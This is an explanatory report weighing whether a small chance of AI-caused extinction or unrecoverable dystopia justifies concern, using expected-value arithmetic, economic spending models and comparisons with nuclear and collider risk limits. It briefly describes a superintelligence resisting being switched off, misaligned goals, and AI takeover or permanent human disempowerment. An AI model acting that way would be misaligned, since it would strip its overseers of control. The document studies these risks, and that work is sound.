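# Dystopia or Utopia from Advanced AI: Does a Small Chance of Catastrophe Justify Concern?

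## The argument and what it claims

Many of the people who build or study artificial intelligence expect it to do enormous good. Some of them also think it could cause human extinction, or a catastrophe that people survive but can never recover from. They argue that even a small chance of this is reason enough to worry. People have long reasoned the same way about nuclear war, engineered pandemics and asteroid strikes. Someone who accepts the argument need not think that disaster is likely, only that the loss would be so large that even a modest probability of it outweighs many other considerations. Opponents dispute the probability, how the argument weighs it against the size of the loss, or the downsides of acting on the argument.

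### The dispute of September 2026

The argument reached a mass audience after Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. He wrote on the social platform X that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

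Coxon's complaint was narrower than the headlines suggested. He called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the competitive pressure around it, but Stanciuc points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) that he did not call it fake. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he had been at Anthropic for only four months and had not seen the company compromise safety to beat a rival, but he feared what would happen as the pressure grew. He also told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction because they are not clever enough to outsmart people on that scale.

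By the next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had replied that Coxon was correct. (Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its makers intend.) Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces both men's posts. Hubinger put his own probability that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. He added that he thinks the risk from present models is low. He worries instead about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors.

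The figure is easy to misreport. It is Hubinger's personal view, not an official Anthropic forecast, as Financial Express stresses. It gives a minimum but no maximum. It covers the period to about 2036, whereas Coxon's "end of the decade" means 2030. A summary in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* merges the two periods by attaching the 10% to "this decade". Hubinger gave no calculation for the figure, so it is good evidence of what one well-placed researcher believes but much weaker evidence of how large the danger is. The Los Angeles Times also reports the cynics' explanation that the big AI companies advertise the danger to attract regulation that would keep out smaller competitors. This explanation fits Coxon poorly, since he left the industry before any of his Anthropic shares had vested.

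### The argument in steps

Neither man set out a full argument in his posts. With the missing steps filled in, it goes roughly like this:

1. Companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning an AI system much more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, and they may succeed within the lifetimes of people now alive.
2. If they succeed, there is a real probability that the result is an existential catastrophe. The system might be misaligned, meaning that its goals or behaviour differ from what its makers intended, or someone might use it to take permanent control of the world.
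3. An existential catastrophe would be a far greater loss than any ordinary disaster, and nobody could undo it.
4. People can do things now that lower the probability.
5. An action is worth taking when the expected loss it prevents is greater than its cost.
6. For at least some of the available actions, the expected loss prevented is greater than the cost.
7. Therefore people should take those actions, even if they think a good outcome much more likely than a bad one.

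A single number such as Hubinger's combines the chance that superintelligence arrives with the chance that it then goes wrong. Someone who thinks superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving by 2036, and a 20% chance of causing extinction if it does, gets a total of 10% (0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1). So does someone who is certain it will arrive and thinks it then has a 10% chance of causing extinction. Quite different news would reassure these two people, even though their totals are the same.

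If nobody has a plan, as Hubinger admits, catastrophe is more likely. But the lack of a plan also weakens the claim that people can do something about the risk now, because money and effort reduce a risk only when somebody knows, at least roughly, how to reduce it.

A person could accept every step of the argument while being 90% confident of utopia and putting the chance of catastrophe at only 2%. Utopia here means a future in which AI has removed most disease, poverty and early death, and people live far better than today.

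### What counts as an existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves argues that extinction alone is a poor definition. One reason is that humanity will certainly die out eventually, if only because the universe will one day be unable to support life, so the catastrophe would be dying out early. Greaves also argues that the biological species matters little in itself, and that it would not be terrible if our distant descendants belonged to a different species that was equally intelligent and equally capable of feeling.

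Extinction also leaves out futures that seem about as bad. An oppressive regime might use advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. A war or pandemic might reduce the survivors to subsistence, and technological civilisation might never recover. Humanity might also face permanent disempowerment, in which people live on, perhaps in comfort, but AI systems make every important decision and nobody can take the power back. This report uses "unrecoverable dystopia" for any bad state of the world that people survive but can never escape.

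The word "never" is hard to apply. Greaves observes that people living just after a totalitarian takeover could not be certain that it was permanent, since there would still be some chance, however small, that the dictatorship would fall. A forecaster who estimates the probability of unrecoverable dystopia therefore has to judge how long it would last as well as whether it would begin. But the wider definition also covers an outcome that may concern people who are unmoved by talk of extinction. Some philosophers doubt that a premature end to humanity would be enormously bad, or bad at all, and Greaves expects that many of them would still consider a permanent global tyranny a catastrophe.

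The choice of definition affects the numbers. Hubinger gave a probability for the death of all humans. His probability of existential catastrophe in the wide sense must be at least as high, because that includes dystopias as well as extinction. People in the debate call such figures P(doom), a person's credence that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, though they differ over the time period, the conditions and what "doom" includes.

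A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. People use credences when they cannot observe how often something happens. Insurers can count how many houses burn down each year, but there is no comparable count of how many civilisations survive building superintelligence.

### The expected-value test

The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If a bridge carrying 500 people has a 2% chance of collapsing and killing them all, the expected loss is 10 lives (0.02 × 500), although the actual number of deaths will be either 0 or 500.

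The mathematician Timothy Gowers applies this to AI in a blog post, *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). Another mathematician, Jacob Tsimerman, had announced straight after receiving a Fields Medal that he was turning to AI safety, and had then set up a Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Gowers agreed to sit on its scientific advisory panel. If mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, he writes, the work is surely worth doing, because the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. He does not spell out the sum, but with a world population of about 8.2 billion it is

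0.001 × 8,200,000,000 = 8,200,000.

The 0.1% has to mean 0.1 percentage points, such as a drop from 10% to 9.9%. If it meant a thousandth of a 10% risk, the reduction would save 820,000 lives.

The number of expected lives saved depends on how many percentage points the risk falls, whatever its starting level. Cutting the risk from 10% to 9.9% saves as many expected lives as cutting it from 1% to 0.9%. The starting level does limit how large the cut can be, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0.05% cannot believe that anyone will cut it by 0.1 percentage points. The argument can therefore appeal to people with very different values of P(doom), but it loses its appeal for people whose values are close to zero.

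Gowers's eight million also differs from the eight million people a vaccine might save. The mathematicians' work has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving everybody, and otherwise makes no difference to whether humanity survives. The expected-value rule treats the two achievements as equal, which many people hesitate to accept. With far smaller probabilities, the rule leads to a puzzle philosophers call Pascal's mugging, in which a promise of vast value outweighs everything else in the calculation despite its minute probability.

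Written generally, the test is to act if

(reduction in probability) × (loss) > cost,

with loss and cost in the same units. Dividing the cost by the loss gives the smallest reduction that would justify the action. The hard quantity to find is the reduction. Gowers puts his 0.1% behind an "if", and offers it as an illustration of the stakes, with no estimate of what an institute of mathematicians could achieve. Suppose that it is a thousand times too generous. The expected saving is then 8,200 lives, which would still be a fine return on a few salaries and nowhere near enough to justify halting an industry.

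### Three conclusions of different strength

People who say that the risk "justifies concern" may mean that it deserves study, that it deserves large spending, or that it justifies slowing or stopping AI. Some invented figures show how much more each response would have to reduce the risk than the one before it. Suppose that the money and talent used for study would otherwise have saved 1,000 lives, that the resources used for a large spending programme would have saved a million, and that a long delay to AI would lead to 50 million deaths because medicines arrive late. Counting only the 8.2 billion people alive now, study would have to lower the probability of extinction by one part in 8.2 million to make up for the lives lost, on average. The spending would have to lower it by one part in 8,200, and the delay by one part in 164, or about 0.6 percentage points.

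Research can therefore be justified even when we are unsure how large the risk is. It requires only that the probability not be so close to zero that research would waste time, and that research can teach us something. Gowers joined the panel for roughly this reason. He was less worried than Tsimerman and did not know how worried he should be, but with so much at stake, he wanted as many people as possible to think seriously about the question.

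A small chance of catastrophe is a much weaker reason for a large budget than for concern. Someone who wants governments to spend heavily has to believe that the spending would meaningfully reduce the risk, and that it would do more good than spending the same money on pandemics, climate change or ordinary disease.

Slowing or stopping is justified only if the delay itself makes catastrophe less likely, and by enough to outweigh the benefits that people lose while they wait. The delay must also be achievable. If the careful companies stop and the careless ones carry on, catastrophe could become more likely. Coxon and Hubinger agree about the danger but differ on how to respond. Coxon left the industry, called for coordination between the companies, and said that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving the capabilities of models. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, where,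 according to Coxon, people believe they must build the technology themselves because nobody else will act responsibly.

Others draw the strongest conclusion. David Krueger, who runs Evitable, a nonprofit that works on society-wide risks from AI, told the Los Angeles Times that "we need to stop AI now". In Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Paul Christiano, formerly head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, argues that developers should probably slow down now so that they can brake later, when it matters most. He puts the odds of an AI takeover at about even if people build AI as fast as they can, which is much higher than Hubinger's floor, so his argument hardly depends on small probabilities.

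### Where the argument came from

The idea dates from 1965, when the British statistician I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at all such tasks could design better machines, which could design better ones again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks introduced the vocabulary for the wider subject and listed a badly programmed superintelligence among those risks. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* argued that a system with almost any final goal would have reason to gather resources and to prevent people from switching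 it off.

In the same year the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in a newspaper that AI might help to end war, disease and poverty, and that its creation would be the biggest event in human history, but that it might also be the last unless people learned to avoid the risks. They complained that hardly anyone was doing serious research on the problem, so they were arguing for more research. In 2023 an open letter asked for a pause in AI experiments, and then on 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released the Statement on AI Risk. Its single sentence called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed, among them the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.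 The sentence contained no probability and no policy, so people could sign it while disagreeing about both. Critics replied that it drew attention away from harms AI was already causing, and the AI researcher Timnit Gebru objected that some of those raising the alarm had themselves invested billions of dollars in the companies concerned. By September 2026 the focus of concern had shifted from extinction in general to the pace of development. Green reports in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (2026) that 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society wrote to its president that month to say how worried people should be about the speed.

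### The three camps

Those who are concerned argue that the probability of catastrophe, even if small, is large enough to call for action now, given how much could be lost. Optimists expect people to find and fix the faults of AI as they have with earlier technologies, and they give serious weight to the benefits that delay would forgo. Sceptics think either that the danger is negligible or that nobody can meaningfully estimate its probability, and Harford asks in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) what a sensible estimate would look like.

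Many people don't fit neatly into any of these. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry's claims, wrote that Coxon exaggerates what AI is likely to do soon, but in the same passage he called Coxon's account of the thinking inside the two companies disconcerting and plausible. Talking Points Memo quotes the passage in *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*.

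## The case for concern from the lives of people alive today

The eight million expected lives in Gowers's calculation are all those of people alive today, so a reader can accept it without caring about future generations. The economist Charles Jones (2025) makes the same argument in dollars in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* American government agencies are willing to spend about $10 million to prevent one expected death. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the United States' annual GDP per person of about $85,000. Even an entirely selfish American should therefore be willing to give up more than a year's income to avoid a 1% chance that AI kills everyone.

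A person would not have to pay the $100,000 all at once. It would protect the rest of their life, perhaps 40 years or more, and if the danger comes once in the next 10 to 20 years, Jones estimates that spending 5–10% of income a year could be appropriate. But this assumes that the spending would remove the risk entirely, and it is much less clear how much of the risk money can remove.

### Where the $10 million comes from

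Suppose that each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call this $10 million the value of a statistical life. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* describes two ways of estimating this value. Researchers can ask people what they would pay, or look at what people do, such as how much extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

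Jones applies the figure to a much bigger risk than those used to estimate it. Someone who would pay $1,000 to escape a 1 in 10,000 risk may not have $100,000 to escape a risk a hundred times larger, and each further $1,000 is harder to give up. Jones's full model allows for this by having people value each dollar more as they have fewer left.

It is harder to account for the fact that everyone would die together. A worker who takes a dangerous job risks only his own life, and his wages don't measure what he would pay to save his children, his friends and everyone else. A perfectly selfish person might not care whether the rest of humanity died with him, but most people would. This suggests that $10 million is too low for extinction, though nobody has measured the right figure. Jones responds by trying values from $5 million to $15 million and treating the selfish calculation as a minimum.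 The $10 million figure also reflects American incomes. People in poorer countries have less to spend on safety, so the average for the whole world would be lower.

### The Covid comparison

Jones writes that he at first thought the question of how much to spend on AI risk was too open-ended for standard economics, but Covid-19 changed his mind. The disease killed about 0.3% of the US population, and Americans responded by limiting their economic activity so much that the country lost nearly 4% of GDP. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade or two is at least as large, so perhaps a similar sacrifice would be worthwhile.

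He concedes that the analogy has many limits. The pandemic was fairly short, and there is little reason to think that 4% was the right amount. It may have been too little. In 2020, Jones, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow calculated that Americans would be willing to give up 28% of GDP to avoid the deaths from Covid, using an early estimate that it would kill 0.44% of people.

The two percentages also mean different things, because Covid killed about 3 people in every 1,000, whereas a 0.3% risk of extinction would most likely kill nobody. Each person's chance of death is the same in both cases, and only that chance matters in Jones's selfish calculation. But people in 2020 could see the hospitals filling up, and they knew that staying at home would slow the spread. The comparison is good evidence that a rich country will give up a great deal when its people can see a danger of this size, but much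 weaker evidence of what they would give up to avoid a danger that may never come.

### Jones's rule, step by step

Suppose a person has an income y, spends x of it on making AI safer, and consumes the rest, c. The probability of extinction, δ, falls as x rises. If the person survives, the rest of their life is worth V. Jones finds the best x by comparing what the last dollar does in each use:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

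The left side is the enjoyment the person loses by consuming one dollar less. The right side is how much that dollar, spent on safety, lowers the risk, times the value of the rest of the person's life, which β discounts a little because it lies in the future. As long as the right side is larger, the person should spend more on safety.

To turn this into a share of income, multiply both sides by x and divide them by u′(c) × c. The left side becomes x/c. If s is the share of income that goes on safety, then x is s × y and c is (1 − s) × y, so x/c is s/(1 − s). Multiplying and dividing the right side by δ gives

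s/(1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of remaining life.

"Effectiveness" is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of remaining life is expressed as a multiple of yearly consumption. The average American consumed about $56,000 in 2023, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption.

Jones then puts in values that he considers cautious. He takes the risk to be 1% over two decades and the effectiveness to be 0.01, so that spending 1% more would lower the risk from 1% to 0.9999%. This gives

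0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

So it could be best to spend about 1.8% of GDP on reducing the risk. This share is proportional to each of the three numbers, at least while it is small, so it falls to 0.18% if spending is ten times less effective.

### The full model

In reality, spending becomes less effective as it grows, because people fund the best projects first, and no amount of money can remove the whole risk. Jones's full model includes both limits. Its baseline assumes that the danger arrives once, after ten years, and that the risk is 1% if nobody spends anything to reduce it. Unlimited spending could halve that risk. Spending a full year's GDP would achieve half of that reduction, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%, as Jones put it in slides from August 2025. The model gives no weight to future generations. An average 40-year-old will have only about 30 years left when the danger arrives,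 so the model values the rest of their life at about 120 years of consumption after discounting, instead of 180.

With these numbers, the best course is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Jones then changes the assumptions one at a time:

| Assumption | Best spending, % of GDP per year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Risk without spending is 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
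| Risk without spending is 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| The danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |

He also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. For example, the risk ranged from 0% to 2%, and the share of it that spending could remove ranged from none to all. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and zero in about 33%.

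The best spending is zero when

(share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove) × (years until the danger) × (willingness to pay)

is less than 1. Willingness to pay here means how much of a year's GDP people would give up to be rid of the removable risk. At baseline it is 0.6, so the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If spending were five times less effective, or if the risk were only 0.1%, the product would fall below 1 and Jones's own model would tell us to spend nothing.

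### Does the calculation hold up?

The baseline result is hard to reconcile with the $10 million value of a life that Jones starts from. At that value, removing the entire 1% risk is worth $100,000 per person. Spending 15.8% of income a year for ten years adds up to 1.58 years of income, or about $88,000 per person even if we count only the $56,000 a year that Americans consume. That spending lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000.

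The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The model measures the value of remaining life in years of consumption but spending as a share of a ten-year period, so the sacrifice counts for only a tenth of what it should. If we measure both in years, the 3 in the condition above becomes 0.3, and the best spending at baseline is zero. The same correction would lower all the percentages in the table and the average from the simulations. It would also change the 1.8% in the short calculation to about 0.18% a year if people spread the spending over ten years.

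This makes the argument from present lives depend even more on how effective the spending is, without refuting it, and Jones assumes that number without measuring it. He acknowledges this in his slides. After working out the $100,000, he calls the case incomplete until we know how effective mitigation is, and he ends by asking which strategies would work, such as slowing down or concentrating on narrow AI for medical research. The simulations don't settle how effective the spending is either, because Jones also chose the ranges. He gave the possibility that money can remove 90% of the risk the same weight as the possibility that it can remove 10%.

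In the slides, Jones says it is straightforward to justify spending $100 billion a year, about a third of 1% of American GDP. That is roughly $300 per American. At $10 million a life, it is worth paying if each year's spending lowers the risk of extinction by 0.003 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.997%. At Jones's baseline effectiveness, it would lower the risk by only about 0.0012 points, so the first $100 billion would have to work about two and a half times as well as that. That seems quite possible to me, because hardly anyone has funded this work and the best projects would presumably get the money first.

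### A cost-benefit case for governments

Shulman and Thornley make a similar argument for a package of policies that covers nuclear war and engineered pandemics as well as AI. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give about a 17% risk per century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. Since some people might survive such a catastrophe, they put an average American's chance of dying in one at about 1% per decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

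They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to Americans works out as follows:

1. A global catastrophe would kill at least five people in every nine, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 expected lives.
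3. At $7 million each, the lowest value in the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. The benefit may come only after ten years. Discounting it at 7% a year, the highest rate that US agencies use, leaves $646 billion.

About 80% of this, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive, so the package passes the test even if we count only their benefits. Shulman and Thornley's best guess is that the package would lower the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost.

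The 0.1 points is a judgement too, not a measurement. They defend it by imagining a huge number of worlds like ours and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This is about twenty times the reduction that Jones's baseline, which isn't measured either, would give for the same money, although they count three dangers and he counts one.

AI safety and governance would also get only about $10 billion of the package. Most of the money would go on biological threats, including a network to look for new pathogens in waterways and wastewater, so the total cost is a poor guide to whether the AI part is worthwhile. If lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, then spending $10 billion on AI is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about 0.0015 points, a 1 in 65,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. Even someone who thinks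 the danger from AI is small could easily accept that the spending would achieve this much.

### Why not appeal to the long-term future?

Both authors are sympathetic to longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. They still think democratic governments should not base policy on the usual longtermist argument, which holds that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. Many people reject this premise, and accepting it would mean that governments should impose extreme sacrifices on people today for tiny reductions in risk. Governments might pay researchers large salaries not to work on dangerous technologies, build underground colonies whose residents could never leave, and cut pensions and medical care to fund it all, but voters would remove any government that tried this.

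Cost-benefit analysis avoids this problem because it starts from what citizens would pay. American agencies have had to use it for major regulations since the Reagan administration. Shulman and Thornley add that it would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a longtermist policy would, because the cheapest and most effective measures pass a cost-benefit test anyway, and further measures achieve less once those are in place. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen escapes, and a 10% chance that it then destroys civilisation, so the total risk is 1%. Halving one of these chances cuts the total risk by half a percentage point, but then halving the other cuts it by only a quarter of a point.

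This argument is convincing for research and disease monitoring, which are cheap. It is less convincing if only a long and costly delay would make AI much safer. The delay might then fail an ordinary cost-benefit test while a longtermist would insist on it, and the two policies would lead to very different levels of risk.

### Limits on risk in other industries

People who distrust all these prices can instead compare AI with dangers that regulators already limit. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard textbook on AI, often makes this comparison. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he takes one in ten million per year as an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown. He argues that an acceptable chance of extinction must then be between one in 100 million and one in a billion, and that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous.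 He told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that the industry was "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million", according to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026).

These multiples depend heavily on the time period used. A nuclear limit applies to one year, while a P(doom) usually covers a decade or more. A 10% risk over ten years is about 1% per year, which is 100,000 times a limit of one in ten million and a million times a limit of one in 100 million. The factor of ten million appears only if the full ten-year risk is compared with a one-year limit of one in 100 million.

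Russell's nuclear figure is also stricter than some common targets. Safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency have recommended keeping the chance of severe core damage below one in 10,000 per reactor per year at existing plants and one in 100,000 at new ones. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) reports that British nuclear waste sites must keep the risk of serious harm to the people most exposed below one in 100,000 per year, and that operators must keep looking for improvements until it is below one in a million per year. Aviation regulators want the probability of any failure that would destroy an airliner to be at most about one in a billion per flight hour. For an aircraft that flew non-stop all year, that would be about nine in a million per year, close to the target for new reactors.

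Russell's main point still holds after these corrections. Even an estimate of only a 0.1% risk of extinction from AI over ten years works out to about one in 10,000 per year. That is the same as the core-damage target for an old reactor, even though a meltdown would not kill everyone and extinction would.

The implications for superintelligence are less clear. Engineers can estimate a reactor's risk by testing its parts and studying past accidents, and they know how to reduce it. Nobody knows how to do either for superintelligence, so a numerical limit would in practice ban it until somebody found out. Russell seems content with that. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he calls for a barrier that developers can cross only after showing that a system is safe, as makers of aeroplanes and medicines must.

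People also accept greater risks when the benefits are greater. A patient may sensibly agree to an operation with a 1% chance of death if the disease is likely to kill him anyway. If AI could cure most diseases, a reactor that only supplies electricity is a poor comparison. In 2024, Jones himself found that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also reduced ordinary mortality.

### Igniting the atmosphere

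In the 1940s, physicists at Los Alamos worried that an atomic bomb might start an unstoppable reaction in the air or the oceans and kill everyone. Emil Konopinski and colleagues studied the question and found strong physical reasons to think this could not happen, but they gave no probability and wanted further work on it.

According to Kent, the physicist Arthur Compton later reportedly told the writer Pearl Buck that he would not have gone ahead with the bomb tests if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. When Kent enquired in 2000, Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem at Los Alamos, replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up and that it was far too large. The number may still show what risk Compton was willing to accept. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk of three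 in a million means about 7,000 expected deaths, and he was weighing that risk against the needs of a world war.

### Particle colliders

The question returned around 2000 with the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York that smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared that it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that would convert everything it touched until it had consumed the Earth. Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson, quoted in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), say that for this to happen, strangelets would have to exist, form fairly stable lumps, carry a negative charge and be small enough for the collider to make.

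Jaffe, Busza and colleagues concluded in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* that well-established physics firmly excluded a catastrophe. They also pointed out that the Moon has survived billions of years of cosmic rays, which have caused about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei at the energies of an earlier collider. They separately considered the fear that a collision might destroy the universe by tipping empty space into a different state. They compared the 2 × 10¹¹ collisions planned at RHIC with about 10⁴⁷ similar ones in nature, and put this risk below 2 × 10⁻³⁶ over the machine's ten-year life.

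The limits on the risk from strangelets were much weaker. Another group put the risk below one in 50 million over the ten years and called this safe. Kent multiplied this limit by the 6 billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. With the most cautious limit from Jaffe and colleagues, one in 100,000, the same calculation gives 60,000. Kent thought it clear that no government would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. The leader of the group that set the one-in-50-million limit called the multiplication "absurd". Jaffe and colleagues had at first described even weaker limits as leaving a comfortable margin of error, but removed the phrase after Kent criticised it.

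Kent stressed that these were upper limits, not estimates. The evidence was consistent with a risk of zero, which is what current theory predicts. He objected that the limits alone could not justify the reassurance people drew from them. A good theoretical argument may still contain a mistake, and *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* describes even a one in a million chance of error as alarmingly high when the whole world is at stake.

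He also proposed a much stricter standard. If British policy does not allow a risk above one in a million per year of killing about five people, consistency requires a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ per year for killing 6 billion. This limit is hard to apply. Kent cites an estimate that the probability of a 10 km asteroid hitting the Earth is about 10⁻⁸ per year, which is ten million times his limit. He accepts that critics may call the standard utopian and that an experiment's benefits should count for something, but he thinks scientists should find out how far they can reduce such risks before giving up on the standard.

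The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva raised the same fears. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) answered them in the same way in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, pointing out that some cosmic rays hit the atmosphere with more energy than the machine can produce. There is no such evidence for AI, because superintelligence has not occurred billions of times in nature as those collisions have. No established theory predicts how a superintelligence would behave either, so nobody can calculate an upper limit on the risk as the physicists did.

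The expected-value argument needs a lower limit on the probability of catastrophe, which is also hard to calculate. Kent (2026), in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, still defends multiplying small probabilities by the number of lives at stake. But he warns that before we let the result sway us, we should be confident that the probability is at least as high as we claim and check whether other dangers deserve the effort more.

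## The case for concern from future generations and from precaution

Kent's calculations, like those of Gowers and Jones, count only people who are alive when the catastrophe happens. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare a war that kills 99% of humanity with a war that kills everyone. With today's population, the second war would kill only about 82 million more people, but Parfit thought it many times worse because it would also prevent all the lives that could have followed. On this impersonal view, possible future people count too, even if our choices decide whether they ever exist. People with a person-affecting view count only effects on people who already exist, so for them the two wars are almost equally bad.

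Other people base their case for concern on precaution rather than on the number of lives at stake. They doubt that anyone can put a reliable probability on catastrophe, and they think this ignorance is itself a reason for caution.

### Bostrom's arithmetic

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimates how many people could live if humanity spread through the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own. If each of its roughly 10¹³ stars supported 10 billion people, 10²³ people could be alive at once, and more than 10 trillion potential lives would be lost for every second that settlement was delayed. He gets a far higher figure by supposing that computers could run human minds. The energy of one star might power 10⁴² operations per second, and simulating a brain takes at most about 10¹⁷, so each star could support 10²⁵ minds and the whole supercluster 10³⁸.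 Bostrom says the exact numbers don't matter as long as they are huge.

These figures look like an argument for developing technology as fast as possible, but Bostrom draws a different conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people can realistically delay technology by only years or decades, so a delay would use up a tiny fraction of the future. Suppose that humanity would last a billion years if it avoided catastrophe, and that every year is equally valuable. Lowering the risk by one percentage point then adds, on average,

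1% × 1,000,000,000 years = 10,000,000 years.

Lowering existential risk by one percentage point would make up for a delay of ten million years, so a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than one in a billion. Bostrom concludes that utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four".

Ten years later, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he showed that the argument needs neither space travel nor digital minds. If Earth could support a billion people at a time for a billion years, and each person lived for a century, there would be 10¹⁶ future lives. Lowering the risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million expected lives (10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶), compared with 82 if only people alive today count.

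The 2013 paper also proposes a rule of thumb called "maxipok", under which people trying to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. William MacAskill and Guive Assadi describe a case where this goes wrong in Forethought's *Against Maxipok* (2026). Suppose a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to 0%, but would also lock in authoritarian control and make the whole future 5% less valuable. If a future with neither extinction nor that government is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the government (99% × 100) and 95 with it. Maxipok favours the government anyway, because it removes the risk of extinction. Bostrom can't easily reply that the world government would itself be an existential catastrophe, since a 5% loss is far smaller than the loss of most of the future's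 potential value. MacAskill and Assadi think the rule assumes that nearly all futures are either very good or nearly worthless.

### Whose future counts, and how much

A person can accept Bostrom's conclusion without being a utilitarian. Bostrom allows that friendship, beauty or noble character might matter as well as happiness. He assumes only that the value of good lives adds up, at least roughly, and that later lives do not count for much less than earlier ones.

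The second condition matters because many economists discount the future. If each year counts for 1% less than the year before, an endless future is worth only as much as the next 100 years would be without discounting. Reducing the risk by one percentage point is then worth a delay of about one year, compared with ten million years in Bostrom's estimate. Many philosophers reject this kind of discounting because they see no reason for suffering to matter less just because it happens later. Bernard (2023), in *Charting the precipice*, points out that a fixed discount weakens the argument far less. If every future life counted for 1% of a present one, however distant, Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives would still count for as much as 10¹⁴ present ones.

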